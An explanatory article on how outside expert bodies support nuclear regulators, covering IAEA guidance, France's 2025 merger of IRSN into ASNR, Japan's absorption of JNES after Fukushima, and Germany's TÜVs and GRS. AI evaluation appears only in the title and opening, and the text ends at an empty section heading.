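# Outside expert bodies as part of a regulator's capacity: nuclear support organizations, national laboratories and AI evaluation

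## What outside expert bodies do for a nuclear regulator

A nuclear regulator is the public body that decides whether a company may build, run and dismantle a reactor, and that inspects the plant in the meantime. Its decisions are legally binding. The work behind them is mostly technical, such as establishing whether the fuel would stay cool after a pipe break, how steel ages under radiation, or how far a release would travel in a given wind. In many countries, people outside the regulator do much of this work. France and Germany set up separate institutes for it, and the United States uses its Department of Energy's national laboratories. Since 2023, several governments have also begun testing advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, with help from outside laboratories, contractors and universities. Anyone comparing the strength of two regulators in either field has to decide how to count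 this outside expertise.

### Definition and types

An outside expert body that supports a nuclear regulator is called a technical support organization (TSO). The nuclear field was slow to agree on what the term covers. The first international conference on TSOs, held in Aix-en-Provence in 2007, drew 170 participants from 45 countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues the international safety standards for nuclear power, recorded in the proceedings that participants wanted common guidance on what a TSO is and how the types differ.

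The guidance came eleven years later, in the IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018), usually cited as TECDOC-1835. It defines a TSO as an organization, or a unit within one, that a regulator or a government has designated "or otherwise recognized" to supply the regulator with expertise and services on nuclear and radiation safety. The IAEA reserves the term for departments and institutes that maintain their expertise over the long term and work mainly in this field, which excludes a professor who advises on a single case. It applies the requirement to work mainly in this field loosely, since its own examples include VTT, Finland's general technical research center.

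A TSO can be inside or outside the regulator. An internal TSO is a unit of the regulator, as in the United States, Canada and Japan. An external TSO is a separate legal entity whose main assignment is to serve the regulator. This is the usual arrangement in Europe (Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Lithuania, Slovakia, Ukraine) and in Russia, China, South Korea and Vietnam. A law may create an external TSO, or the regulator may found one or choose one by tender. It may be a non-profit institute or a commercial firm. Britain's entry in the IAEA's list, for example, is a directorate of the engineering company Amec Foster Wheeler. Some external TSOs work under the regulator's direction, some carry out specific contracts, and some, especially those created by law, have only general objectives to meet.

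The IAEA gathered figures for 2015 from the bodies that contributed to the document. Staff here means permanent staff who work on TSO tasks.

| Country | TSO | Position | Staff | Budget (€ million) | Research as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | IRSN | external | 1,624 | 280 | 41% |
| China | Nuclear and Radiation Safety Center | external | 630 | 25 | 52% |
| South Korea | Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety | external | 530 | 88 | 15% |
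| Germany | GRS | external | 350 | 60 | 54% |
| Canada | Technical Support Branch of the regulator | internal | 280 | 24 | 3–5% |
| United States | Research office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | internal | 205 | 90 | 55% |
| Belgium | Bel V | external | 80 | 12 | 10% |

### One licensing question from start to finish

Suppose a company applies for a license to run a pressurized water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. If a large pipe in the cooling circuit breaks, emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, they draw the spilled water back up through a filter from a sump at the bottom of the reactor building. By then the jet from the broken pipe has torn insulation off nearby pipes, and the fibers may clog the filter and cut the flow to the pumps. In its safety case, the analysis it uses to argue that the plant is safe, the company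 calculates that enough water will get through.

In its terms of reference, the regulator now asks whether the company assumed enough debris, whether its formula for the pressure loss across the filter holds for this mixture of fibers and particles, and how much margin the pumps keep. The TSO then follows a sequence that the IAEA lays out. It reviews the request, makes a preliminary analysis of the submission and the risks, and draws up an assessment program that includes its choice of methods and tools.

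The TSO's engineers then check the company's calculations for errors and run verification studies and calculations of their own, typically with computer codes (programs that simulate, for instance, the flow of water and steam through a plant). They vary the assumptions to see when the answer changes. Where a code lacks good data, they need an experiment. Clogged sump filters are one example. A paper in the IAEA's *Challenges Faced by Technical and Scientific Support Organizations* (2021), the proceedings of a 2018 conference in Brussels, describes a test series named VIKTORIA that investigated this filtering system under accident conditions. Other people or other methods are then used to verify the results.

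The TSO's report to the regulator states its terms of reference and limits, gives the company's position next to the TSO's own, and ends with clear conclusions and any recommendations. When experts disagree, as they may well over something like fiber beds, the IAEA wants the TSO to record the differing opinions and the gaps in knowledge, and still commit to a conclusion. It also wants the reasoning to be traceable, so that the regulator can later use the file to defend its decision.

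The regulator then decides whether to accept the safety case, require a larger filter as a condition of the license, send the company back for more tests, or refuse the application. An external TSO has no direct part in that decision. It also cannot make up for a deficient safety case by doing the missing analysis itself, because the applicant has the prime responsibility for safety. According to the assessment guide from ETSON (2013), the network of European TSOs, the value of a review depends on the experts' competence, independence and integrity, and on a transparent process.

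Besides reviewing license applications, TSOs supply the scientific basis for new rules and sometimes write the first draft, which the regulator then reviews and approves. They help to plan inspections and send specialists along, and a few conduct inspections themselves. Bel V does so in Belgium, and Korean law assigns whole categories of inspection to the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety. In an emergency, a TSO may run a response center, send out mobile laboratories and forecast where contamination will spread. Many also monitor radioactivity in air, water and food, keep the register of workers' radiation doses, and search reports of minor faults for patterns that could precede an accident. TSOs also do some of this work for other clients. IRSN supported the French health and labor ministries as well as the nuclear regulator, and Russia's TSO, SEC NRS, has assisted regulators in Vietnam,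 Belarus, Turkey, Bangladesh and Jordan.

### Why regulators do not keep all of this in-house

A regulator's need for experts is uneven. A country may go many years without reviewing a new reactor design and then need dozens of specialists at once, in fields as different as earthquake engineering and software reliability. A regulator that employed enough experts for such a review would have many of them idle between reviews. The IAEA points out that an organization with a research arm has enough staff to handle these changes in demand, because people can move between research and reviews. It also has the facilities to run tests. Few regulators could justify building an experimental loop for one licensing question, but a research institute can spread the cost over years of projects and several foreign partners.

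Research also keeps experts competent. Specialists who only read other people's safety cases slowly lose touch with the methods in them. Running experiments and writing codes keeps them current, trains newcomers, and sometimes reveals a problem before any applicant has raised it. The IAEA acknowledges that a TSO with research capability costs more than one without, and reports a common view that gaining and maintaining expertise takes about as much of a TSO's resources as direct support to the regulator does. Practice varies widely. In the 2015 figures, research took more than half of GRS's budget but only about a twentieth of the budget of Canada's support branch.

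None of this requires a separate body. A regulator could run its own research office, as the American one does. The argument for separation is about scientific freedom. The IAEA holds that a TSO should manage itself independently and choose its own methods and research, since an institute under the regulator's full control may lose impartiality and credibility. That is plausible, but the bodies that contributed to TECDOC-1835 are themselves TSOs, most of them external, so one would expect them to favor the arrangement. TECDOC-1835 also makes a fair case for the internal model. The regulator can consult its experts without a tender or a contract, the experts know its procedures, and they have fewer other clients whose interests could interfere. But they lack competition, so they must take particular care not to fall behind.

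Even technical support organizations (TSOs) inside the regulator commonly buy help from laboratories and universities. The regulator's choice is therefore how much expertise to keep in-house and how much to obtain elsewhere, and the IAEA has rules for obtaining it elsewhere.

### The rules on outside advice

In the IAEA's safety standards, requirements, which use the word "shall", carry more authority than guides, which use "should". States decide whether to adopt the standards, except in operations that the IAEA assists, where the standards are binding. Requirement 20 of the general safety requirements known as GSR Part 1, which the IAEA reproduces in TECDOC-1835, obliges the regulator to obtain expert advice as necessary, but adds that this "shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities". If the regulator relies on the TSO's calculation about the sump filter and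 the calculation turns out to be wrong, the regulator is still responsible for the decision.

The IAEA used to give more detailed advice in a separate guide, *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (2013), which covered dedicated support organizations, commercial contractors, other countries' regulators, advisory committees, universities and individual consultants. In 2018 the IAEA replaced it with *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12), which covers both outside experts and the regulator's own staffing. GSG-12 links the independence of a regulator's decisions to the competence of its staff, and recommends that the regulator have enough in-house expertise to assess advisory bodies' recommendations, outside experts' work and applicants' submissions.

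A regulator that meets this condition is an informed customer (some writers prefer "intelligent customer"). It has enough expertise of its own to set the question, check the answer and, if necessary, reject it. In the sump filter example, an informed customer would notice if the TSO had tested glass fiber when the plant's pipes are insulated with mineral wool, and would send the report back. A regulator without anyone who understands filters can only pass on the TSO's opinion as its own, so the TSO in effect makes a decision that is formally the regulator's. Staying informed is difficult because the IAEA's point about research also applies to the regulator. If experts maintain their skills by doing analysis, a regulator that sends all its analysis out has to find another way to keep its staff able to spot errors in it.

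Outside advisers may also have conflicts of interest. The companies that need reactor expertise are the regulated ones, so the best-qualified adviser has often worked for the applicant or hopes to. GSR Part 1 requires arrangements that keep advisers free of such conflicts. If the only available expertise comes from a body whose interests may conflict with the regulator's, GSR Part 1 allows the regulator to use that body, provided the regulator monitors the work and checks the advice for bias.

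The IAEA says that a TSO serving both the regulator and the industry should not use the same analyses, people, equipment or tools for both. The rules on analyses and people are firm. A TSO that reviews a new plant for the regulator must stay out of the applicant's side of the licensing process altogether, and nobody should review their own work. The rules on equipment and tools apply only where an equally reliable alternative exists, and the IAEA acknowledges that in many areas the regulator's experts and the industry's use the same codes and experimental methods. Separate teams are then the minimum. They guard against favoritism but do little about an error in a shared code, which would lead both teams to the same wrong answer. The problem is worse in countries new to nuclear power, which may not have enough specialists to staff two organizations.

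### Why headcounts mislead

Comparisons between regulators usually rest on staff numbers, often described in terms of payroll and full-time equivalents (FTEs). A regulator's payroll is the people it employs itself. An FTE is one person's full working year, a unit used to add up part-time, shared and contracted work.

A regulator's payroll includes technical support staff only if they work inside the regulator, although the IAEA describes the activities of a technical support organization (TSO) as essentially the same inside or outside it. A comparison of regulators' payrolls for 2015 would therefore include Canada's 280 support staff and the American regulator's 205 researchers, but leave out all 350 people at GRS and all 1,624 at IRSN. Counting everyone at every external TSO would overstate the total, since some of IRSN's people were working for other ministries.

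The American figure is also incomplete. The research office had about €440,000 per staff member, compared with roughly €170,000 at both IRSN and GRS. This is most likely because the office spends much of its money on research by others, mainly the national laboratories, whose staff the table leaves out. Counting rules range from excluding all outsiders to including everyone who has agreed to help, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two regulators. A reorganization can also change the ranking. When France merged IRSN into its nuclear regulator in 2025, the regulator's payroll jumped, but the number of nuclear experts in the country stayed the same.

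## France and Japan: merging the expert body into the regulator

Until 2025, two public bodies shared the work of nuclear safety in France. The Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), an independent authority since 2006, inspected the plants and made most of the decisions. The government made the largest ones, such as whether to permit a new reactor, after hearing ASN's advice. The Institut de radioprotection et de sûreté nucléaire (IRSN), created under a 2001 law, did most of the technical analysis. On 1 January 2025, France merged the two into one authority, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR).

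Japan had made a similar move in March 2014, when its new Nuclear Regulation Authority absorbed a support organization called JNES. The two countries had different reasons. Inquiries into the 2011 Fukushima accident had found that Japan's regulators knew too little to stand up to the companies they regulated. In France, leading supporters of the merger agreed that the old system had worked well and defended the change as preparation for a new generation of reactors.

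### ASN and IRSN before the merger

At the end of 2024 ASN had 541 staff, 319 at headquarters and 222 in its regional divisions, and 332 of them were qualified inspectors. Fifty-seven were on secondment from IRSN, the fire services, the atomic energy commission (CEA) and the radioactive waste agency (Andra). CEA and Andra run nuclear sites, so some of ASN's staff were on loan from organizations it regulated.

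IRSN was more than three times as large. In November 2024 its director general, Jean-Christophe Niel, told OPECST, an office of deputies and senators that advises the French Parliament on science and technology, that the institute had 1,800 staff. He said 25 to 30 percent of its activity was support for ASN, 40 percent was research, and 30 percent was monitoring and support for other authorities (OPECST, *Audition conjointe de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) et de l'Institut*, 2024). ASN gave a similar proportion for the end of 2022, when 433 of IRSN's 1,744 employees worked on support for ASN.

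IRSN's other clients mattered later, when the government had to decide which parts of the institute to merge. IRSN answered to the ministers for the environment, defense, energy, research and health. It advised the separate authority that regulates military nuclear sites, as well as the foreign ministry, whose need for nuclear expertise had grown with the war in Ukraine. It kept the national accounts of nuclear material and the register of workers' radiation doses, and it measured radioactivity around the former test sites in French Polynesia. It also sold services, including badges that record how much radiation a worker has received.

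According to an older ASN web page, *Technical support*, IRSN had a budget of €212 million in 2012 and spent €84 million of it, or 40 percent, on support for ASN. Ten years later, this support took a quarter of IRSN's staff. The budget share may be higher because it includes research that fed into IRSN's opinions. The state's research budget covered €46.4 million of the 2012 support, and a levy on the operators of nuclear sites, dating from the end of 2010, covered the other €37.6 million. By 2024 the levy brought in about €60 million a year.

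Counts of the opinions vary. ASN's older page gives an average of 700 a year. *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection*, a slide presentation by the head of ASNR's Lyon division (Durliat, 2025), appears to give 399 documents delivered to ASN in 2024, of which 179 were formal expert opinions. The older average probably included shorter notes, since the drop is too steep to reflect a fall in workload at a time when the number of files was growing.

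### How ASN obtained an opinion

ASN and IRSN worked under five-year agreements, the last of which was to run from 2022 to 2026, and yearly protocols that listed what IRSN would do for ASN. ASN's president sat on IRSN's board, and a 2015 law gave ASN a say in planning the support it received. ASN was thus a large and influential client of IRSN but did not run it.

For a question such as the clogged sump filter, ASN sent IRSN a request. IRSN's experts questioned the operator directly, did their analysis and returned an opinion. ASN's staff then prepared the decision, weighing the opinion together with matters that an expert is supposed to leave aside, such as whether a modification was feasible and how soon the operator could make it.

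For the files with the highest stakes, ASN also consulted one of seven standing committees of experts, whose members came from universities, associations, research bodies and industry. The committee usually read IRSN's report, heard from the people who wrote it, and sent ASN's director general its own written opinion. ASN could also get advice without going through IRSN. It hired engineering firms and an environmental association for particular studies, and once consulted English and Belgian experts about waste at MELOX, a fuel plant, to compare their views with IRSN's assessment. Few regulators have a second source of this kind, and it helped ASN remain an informed customer.

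ASN began publishing the committees' opinions in 2009, together with its positions on them. Under the 2015 law, IRSN also published its opinions, in consultation with the authority that had requested them. Anyone could therefore compare the two institutions' documents and see where the regulator had departed from its experts' advice.

### The case for merging

President Emmanuel Macron based his decision to merge the two bodies on a report that the government kept confidential. OPECST then influenced the details through a July 2023 report by its chairman, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, and the deputy Jean-Luc Fugit. Several of their suggestions ended up in the law of 21 May 2024. According to its title, the law is meant to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry.

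The main argument for the merger was workload. Pierre Henriet, a deputy and OPECST's first vice-chairman, expected the number of decisions before the regulator to double or triple within ten years, and said that the law was not a criticism of how either body had worked. Karine Herviou, IRSN's deputy director general for nuclear safety, listed the work she already had, which included the fourth ten-yearly review of France's 1,300-megawatt reactors, the files for the EPR2 (the planned new large reactor), and the first submissions for small reactors of unfamiliar design. Supporters argued that a single authority would plan all this work once instead of twice.

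Pierre-Marie Abadie, the incoming president of ASNR, argued for the merger on organizational grounds. He granted that having separate bodies keeps the two professions clearly separate and lets each adapt to its own work. But he said that each institution also tends to assert itself against the other, and that the two do not necessarily share one strategy or program. In his view, a single authority can plan its research and reviews together and offer staff careers that span both, provided that it is very strict about its procedures.

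ASN commissioner Olivier Dubois gave the example of concrete in power plants. Inspectors see it deteriorate on site, and he said that in a single authority their observations would reach the experts and researchers who study the causes. Bernard Doroszczuk, ASN's outgoing president, expected the merger to help in emergencies, because ASN was responsible for warning neighboring countries after an accident while IRSN's teams took the radiation measurements in the field. He also noted that some important foreign regulators already had their expertise in-house, so ASN and IRSN had been visiting the same counterparts separately.

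There was little evidence, however, that a merger would speed up decisions. Abadie himself told OPECST that the reform would not free enough resources to handle the coming files. Herviou thought it might have no direct effect on how long reviews took. She said it could even slow them down, because some operators used to answering a technical institute's questionnaires now wondered whether a more senior manager had to sign answers to an authority.

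A staff shortage is a simpler explanation for slow reviews. ASN and IRSN jointly asked for 29 additional posts for 2025, and by November the government had granted three. Doroszczuk warned that delaying this hiring would affect how long expert reviews take, since new specialists need time to train.

### The case against

Niel, who had run ASN for ten years before he moved to IRSN, was the most careful of the critics. He was preparing the merger and did not openly oppose it at the hearing, but he reminded OPECST that every audit, including Parliament's own, had found that the existing system worked well. He saw a cultural difference between a research institute, which collaborates and competes with its peers, and an authority, which tells others what to do. IRSN had about a hundred doctoral students and recruited thirty a year, and he doubted that good researchers would come as readily to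 a body inside the state. He also read out a sentence from OPECST's 2023 report warning that the new organization might at first make no progress, or even slip back a little, before it improved.

Opponents of the merger objected on principle that expertise should stay separate from decision-making. Herviou described the old system as a balance between three parties (operator, expert and authority), which the merger would reduce to two. Senator Daniel Salmon said the law required the new authority to unite expertise and decision-making and to separate them at the same time. He thought France was giving up an effective system for a much vaguer one.

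Other critics were suspicious of the motive for the merger. Maxime Laisney, a deputy who had obtained the confidential report, saw in it the president's wish to control decisions about civil nuclear power and a willingness to accommodate operators who wanted somewhat less demanding safety rules. His colleague Dominique Voynet asked for the report to be published. Outsiders can hardly judge Laisney's reading without it, and keeping it secret did not help the government's case.

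Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy and sociologist, asked what would happen to research that exposed weaknesses or departed from the official line. As a warning, he cited a social scientist and Fukushima specialist whom IRSN had dismissed in 2021. But IRSN was then separate from the regulator, and nobody had yet proposed a merger. The case therefore also shows that an institute's independence from the regulator does not guarantee its researchers' independence from their own management.

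Much of the criticism concerned the timetable. Gérard Leseul, another deputy, had tabled a bill to postpone the merger by a year. Seven weeks before the merger, IRSN's accounting software could not fully communicate with the state's, and Abadie's team had only just obtained the three special computers needed to pay the staff. IRSN had to write 2,500 letters telling its partners that their contracts were being transferred to another body, and Niel mentioned that officials at the US Department of Energy might have questions about the transfer. Most of these worries faded quickly. At a hearing on 16 January 2025, Abadie reported that the authority had been working since New Year's Day, that everyone had a post and that the payroll system had passed its tests (OPECST, *Présentation du projet de règlement intérieur de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, 2025).

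### How ASNR keeps experts and decisions apart

ASNR has five commissioners, who serve for six years and cannot be reappointed. They make the major decisions, and one of them, the president, has authority over the departments. The law requires ASNR to separate the people responsible for an expert assessment from those responsible for the decision, and leaves the details to internal rules. It also required ASNR to present these rules to OPECST. The Senate added that requirement despite the government's reservations, the National Assembly removed it, and a joint committee of the two chambers restored it.

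Under the rules, each file has two leaders, one who steers the expert assessment and one who coordinates the review that turns it into a decision. They discuss the question before the experts start and exchange information throughout, but different people approve the results of the assessment and the review. Abadie admitted that the first draft had satisfied nobody. It used the word "orders" six times for requests for expertise, as though the reviewers were customers of the experts, and the staff objected that real cooperation was less rigid. He also added a clause that commits ASNR to take up early warning signs, so that an expert can raise a safety concern that no reviewer has asked about.

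Before 2025, an ASN manager who disliked an expert opinion had to deal with another institution that had its own board and its own ministers. Now the manager and the expert who wrote the opinion work in one hierarchy under the same president. The rules that separate them may well hold in ordinary cases. Disagreements over expensive decisions under time pressure are harder, and one year of operation is too short to show how ASNR handles them.

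Publication changed less than the critics had feared, although its timing shifted. The law requires ASNR to publish its expert assessments at the same time as the related decisions, unless it chooses otherwise, for instance to help the public take part. According to Durliat's slides, ASNR normally publishes an opinion with the signed decision, or with the draft decision if it is consulting the public. When a long review produces many opinions before a single final decision, ASNR publishes them in monthly batches. It also publishes opinions that lead to no decision in monthly batches. It publishes opinions written for other authorities only if those authorities agree.

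The practice is therefore fairly open for the largest cases. In routine cases, however, the public learns the experts' views only after ASNR has made its decision, and ASNR itself chooses when to make exceptions.

The standing committees have become more important as an outside check because the specialists who used to write IRSN's reports to them now write as employees of the regulator. Dubois therefore wanted the committees to examine the reports thoroughly and give a second opinion. According to *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection*, the chapter on institutions in ASNR's annual report, the committee on reactors gave three opinions in 2025 on the EPR2 reactors planned at Penly, in Normandy, covering safety systems, accident studies and external hazards.

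ASNR now spends little on other outside advice. It committed about €211,000 to it in 2025, out of a budget of €359 million. A scientific council of eight to fifteen outsiders was still being formed at the end of the year, and the legally required ethics committee first met on 11 December.

The merger also created a regulator that has to inspect itself. ASNR took over IRSN's laboratories, which use radioactive sources. Inspectors who have no connection with these laboratories now inspect them as they would a hospital, and ASNR publishes the findings.

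### Staff and money before and after

| Body | Date | Staff | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSN | end of 2022 | 1,744 | 433 on support for ASN |
| IRSN | November 2024 | about 1,800 | |
| ASN | end of 2024 | 541 | 332 inspectors, 57 on secondment |
| ASNR | 1 January 2025 | 2,085 | 325 inspectors |
| ASNR | end of 2025 | 2,126 | 367 inspectors, 24 on secondment |

ASN and IRSN together had about 2,340 people at the end of 2024, and ASNR started with some 250 fewer. Most of the gap is explained by the 200 of IRSN's 1,800 employees who, by Niel's figures, were not due to join the new authority. The rest probably comes from rounding and from people both bodies had counted. The radiation badge service went to CEA. The experts on military installations went to work for the armed forces ministry, although CEA formally became their employer. France lost no experts through these transfers, but IRSN's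 emergency teams had included people from the defense side, and in November 2024 the two sides had not yet agreed on how to work together in an accident at a military site.

The badge service was a commercial business whose customers could leave. In a slightly embarrassing side effect of the merger, ASN extended its contract for American badges to former IRSN employees, who stopped wearing the badges their own institute had made.

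By headcount, the merged authority is mostly an institute of experts. Inspectors made up 61 percent of ASN's staff but make up 17 percent of ASNR's. Three quarters of ASNR's employees have private-law contracts, as at IRSN, and the rest are public servants. The public servants' unions asked for a guarantee that the public-servant share of staff would not shrink. Abadie refused because it would have limited his freedom in recruiting, and the unions in turn declined to give an opinion on the internal rules. Even without the guarantee, inspectors with police powers must be public servants.

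ASNR's staff grew by 41 during 2025, so the totals don't show the feared exodus. This is weak evidence, because experienced specialists may have left and been replaced by beginners. ASNR's ethics officer gave 21 opinions that year on individual employees' next career steps, but these cover only the cases that reached him. The director general wants to encourage moves between ASNR and the organizations it oversees, because specialists are scarce and the moves spread knowledge. He relies on the ethics committee to keep oversight impartial. Specialists who come from those organizations can bring the same conflict of interest as outside advisers who have worked for an applicant, but they now hold posts inside the regulator.

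Funding rose at first, from the €322.9 million Parliament gave ASN and IRSN for 2024, counting the operators' levy, to €359 million for ASNR in 2025. Abadie had told OPECST that the new budget included a correction of about €20 million and pay rises of €15.7 million. Together these account for almost all of the increase, so it paid for very little additional capacity. ASNR expected about another €25 million from research grants and paid services.

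As of December 2025, the draft budget for 2026 was lower, at €350.3 million, with no new posts. Pay was to rise slightly, but funding for running costs and investment was to fall by a tenth, from €135.3 million to €121.5 million. ASNR was also to take over some bills that year that the finance ministry used to pay. Abadie had warned in 2024 that budget adjustments affect research first because it has the fewest fixed commitments.

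The operators' levy also no longer goes to the experts. ASNR did not collect it in 2025, and when the state recovered the €60 million through an advance on the next year's tax, the money went into the general budget. The expert work now depends on the annual vote in Parliament. France began 2025 without a budget, and the emergency rules that carried over the previous year's spending did not carry over the levy, so ASNR was short of operating funds in its first weeks.

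The reorganization has been gradual. On the first day, ASNR merged only the support functions, such as personnel, finance and international relations, and set up a single emergency center, which ASN and IRSN staff had tested together the previous autumn. The research, assessment, review and inspection departments continued side by side, much as before. ASN had expected a common computer system to be a huge short-term expense. ASNR agreed on the principles for merging the core departments in June 2025 and planned to present a full proposal to staff representatives in spring 2026.

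Supporters had promised gains from closer work between inspectors, reviewers and researchers. Those gains depend on this second stage, so the results for 2025 show little more than that ASNR could keep the work going. The law provided for a second progress report to OPECST by 1 July 2026, and ASNR is preparing for an IAEA peer review in 2027.

### Japan after Fukushima

Japan already had a dedicated expert body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), when the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The government had set up JNES in 2003, after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, admitted to falsifying inspection records. JNES had roughly 400 employees. It supported the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), with safety analyses and carried out some of the legally required inspections. NISA belonged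 to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body under the Cabinet Office, checked NISA's reviews.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament and led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa concluded that the regulators lacked both the expertise and the commitment to ensure safety. It found that their lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The report cites an example from the early 1990s, when the Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power, which later destroyed the reactors at Fukushima. The Nuclear Safety Commission decided against such a rule and asked the operators to write the justification.

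The commission also found that NISA knew about measures the United States had ordered for its plants after the September 2001 attacks, but had not passed them on to Japanese operators. A separate government inquiry, led by Yotaro Hatamura, recommended that the next regulator recruit and keep first-rate specialists. Under the ministry's normal career system, officials changed posts every few years and seldom had time to become experts.

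JNES had not prevented any of this. It could analyze the questions NISA gave it, but it could not make NISA ask them or act on the answers. According to the commission, NISA lacked both the knowledge and the willingness to use expert advice well. A larger expert body would therefore probably not have been enough, and Japan replaced the regulator as well.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 as an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, with a little under 500 staff, most of them from the old bodies. The law that created it already provided for it to absorb JNES, but the merger took until 1 March 2014, partly because JNES employees had to become civil servants. The merger brought the authority to about 1,000 people. The authority set up its own research department and a training center. Niel's remark to OPECST that no safety regulator carries out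 research itself was therefore a little too strong, though Japan's authority has nothing on the scale of IRSN's laboratories.

An IAEA review team visited in January 2016, almost two years after the merger. It praised the speed with which Japan had built an independent regulator and written the lessons of the accident into its rules. Although the authority's staff had doubled, the team still advised it to attract competent and experienced people and to improve their skills through training, research and cooperation abroad. It also advised changing the inspection system to give inspectors more freedom to choose what to inspect and when. Japan amended the law in 2017 and introduced a new inspection program in April 2020.

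The Japanese authority also still depends on outsiders. Much of its experimental research takes place at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a public research body whose safety research center is one of the authority's technical support organizations. The authority also regulates the agency's research reactors. In November 2015 it judged the agency unfit to operate Monju, a troubled prototype fast reactor, and recommended that the government find another operator. The agency's safety researchers continued to work for the authority.

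## Germany and South Korea: experts outside the ministry

Germany and South Korea have kept their experts outside the regulator, whereas France and Japan brought theirs onto the regulator's staff. German authorities hire experts to examine particular questions and then decide for themselves. In South Korea, the law assigns reviews and inspections to an expert institute more than three times the size of the regulator.

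### How Germany divides the work

Germany divides nuclear regulation between the federal government and its 16 states. The states carry out most federal laws, including the Atomic Energy Act, so a state ministry licenses and inspects each nuclear plant and orders any safety measures. The federal environment ministry (BMUKN) prepares the national safety requirements and supervises the states. BMUKN's *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2025) treats the federal and state authorities together as the regulatory body. The government wrote it for the 2026 review meeting under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty whose members examine each other's safety systems.

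The federal ministry can examine whether a state's decision was lawful and whether it was sensible. If the ministry disagrees, it talks to the state first, and BMUKN reports that this is usually enough. As a last resort, it can instruct the state what to decide, and it then takes over responsibility for the substance. The state still issues the decision, because only the states deal with the operators. Radioactive waste is an exception. A federal office, BASE, licenses the storage and transport of nuclear fuel and is gradually taking over the licensing and supervision of waste repositories.

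If tests showed that the sump filter at one plant might clog, the state ministry would deal with that plant and could order a larger filter. The federal ministry would check whether other plants had the same weakness and whether the national rules needed changing. The two ministries usually get expert advice from different places.

### The TÜVs as appointed experts

State ministries mostly turn to the TÜVs (Technische Überwachungsvereine, or technical inspection associations), private organizations that also carry out compulsory car inspections and sell testing and certification to industry. Three of them, TÜV Nord, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, act as general experts for the states' nuclear supervision. The Atomic Energy Act allows the authorities to consult experts, and according to BMUKN the states do so "regularly and extensively" because the inspections cover many disciplines and need special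 equipment.

Framework agreements require the TÜVs to keep the necessary expertise and staff over the long term. The TÜV responsible for a plant is on site almost permanently, carrying out inspections and tests, and gets to know the whole plant over the years. Its experts have access at all times and can demand information from the operator. They cannot give the operator orders, but they must immediately tell the state about anything that requires official action.

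When they assess an application, the experts do their own calculations, preferably with methods and computer codes that differ from the applicant's. This exceeds the IAEA's minimum of separate teams, although "preferably" allows exceptions. The state ministry sets the scope of the assessment and may reach a different conclusion from the experts.

BMUKN says officials need broad, generalist knowledge to judge these assessments. They must notice when an expert has left out a relevant area and reach a decision when experts differ. Some states have also appointed technical coordinators, who specialize in one field and help their colleagues with every plant.

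This seems a reasonable minimum for an informed customer, but it has become harder to maintain. Many experienced officials have retired, applicants for their posts often have no nuclear background, and BMUKN assumes that a new official needs three years of training. Part of this training consists of seminars held by GRS, the federal government's main adviser. Officials therefore learn how to judge experts partly from an expert body, which is hard to avoid in a small field.

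BMUKN estimates that licensing and supervising one plant takes 30 to 40 people a year, including both officials and experts. It gives no separate figure for the experts, so the TÜVs' share of the work is unclear. In 2025 six plants in four states still came under the Convention, although none was producing electricity. If the estimate still holds for closed plants, which is doubtful, the six would need 180 to 240 people. On the federal side, about 40 people in the ministry's nuclear safety directorate, 19 in its radiation protection directorate and 35 at BASE work on matters that the Convention covers. About 25 of the 40 in the nuclear safety directorate have a scientific or technical background.

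### GRS, the federal government's adviser

The federal ministry has so few specialists of its own that it depends on outside advice. Most of it comes from the Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a non-profit company based in Cologne and founded to help the federal government carry out its duties under nuclear law. GRS has been the country's central expert organization for nuclear safety since 1977, according to its *Facts & figures*. The ministry also hires smaller firms and the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute.

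GRS had 354 staff at the end of 2025, 292 of them scientists and technicians, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025* (2026). The 208 people in Cologne include most of the reactor safety analysts and radiation protection specialists. In Garching, near Munich, 72 people develop computer codes for accidents and study plant safety. The 46 in Braunschweig work on radioactive waste repositories, and the 28 in Berlin work mainly on cooperation with authorities in central and eastern Europe.

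GRS had revenue of €47.1 million in 2025. About 42 percent of its work was for the environment ministry and two federal offices, BASE and the radiation protection office. Another 32 percent was research that the same ministry funded. The research ministry and the federal company for radioactive waste disposal, BGE, accounted for about 6 percent each. Most of the rest came from other public bodies, the TÜVs and foreign clients.

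The best-known products of this research are GRS's accident codes. ATHLET simulates the flow of water, steam and heat through a reactor's cooling circuit. COCOSYS does the same for the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and shows, for example, where hydrogen would collect. GRS combines them in a package called AC².

GRS recently used AC² to recalculate a version of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which part of the core melted. In the model, it replaced the zirconium alloy tubes that hold the fuel with tubes of iron, chromium and aluminum. With zirconium, the rods heated to more than 2,200 °C and melted even though emergency cooling had started. With the other alloy, they heated more slowly, and water covered the core again before they could melt. Several manufacturers want to sell such "accident-tolerant" fuel, and a regulator can use calculations like this one to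 check how much safety it adds.

The codes also need checking. GRS led a comparison in which ten organizations from seven countries calculated how fuel rods slowly deform during long-term storage. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology had measured the deformation in an experiment. Most results agreed well with the measurements, but two participants greatly underestimated the deformation because they had calibrated their models for reactors in operation. Such errors are a good reason for German experts to avoid the applicant's codes when they can.

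### How independent are the experts?

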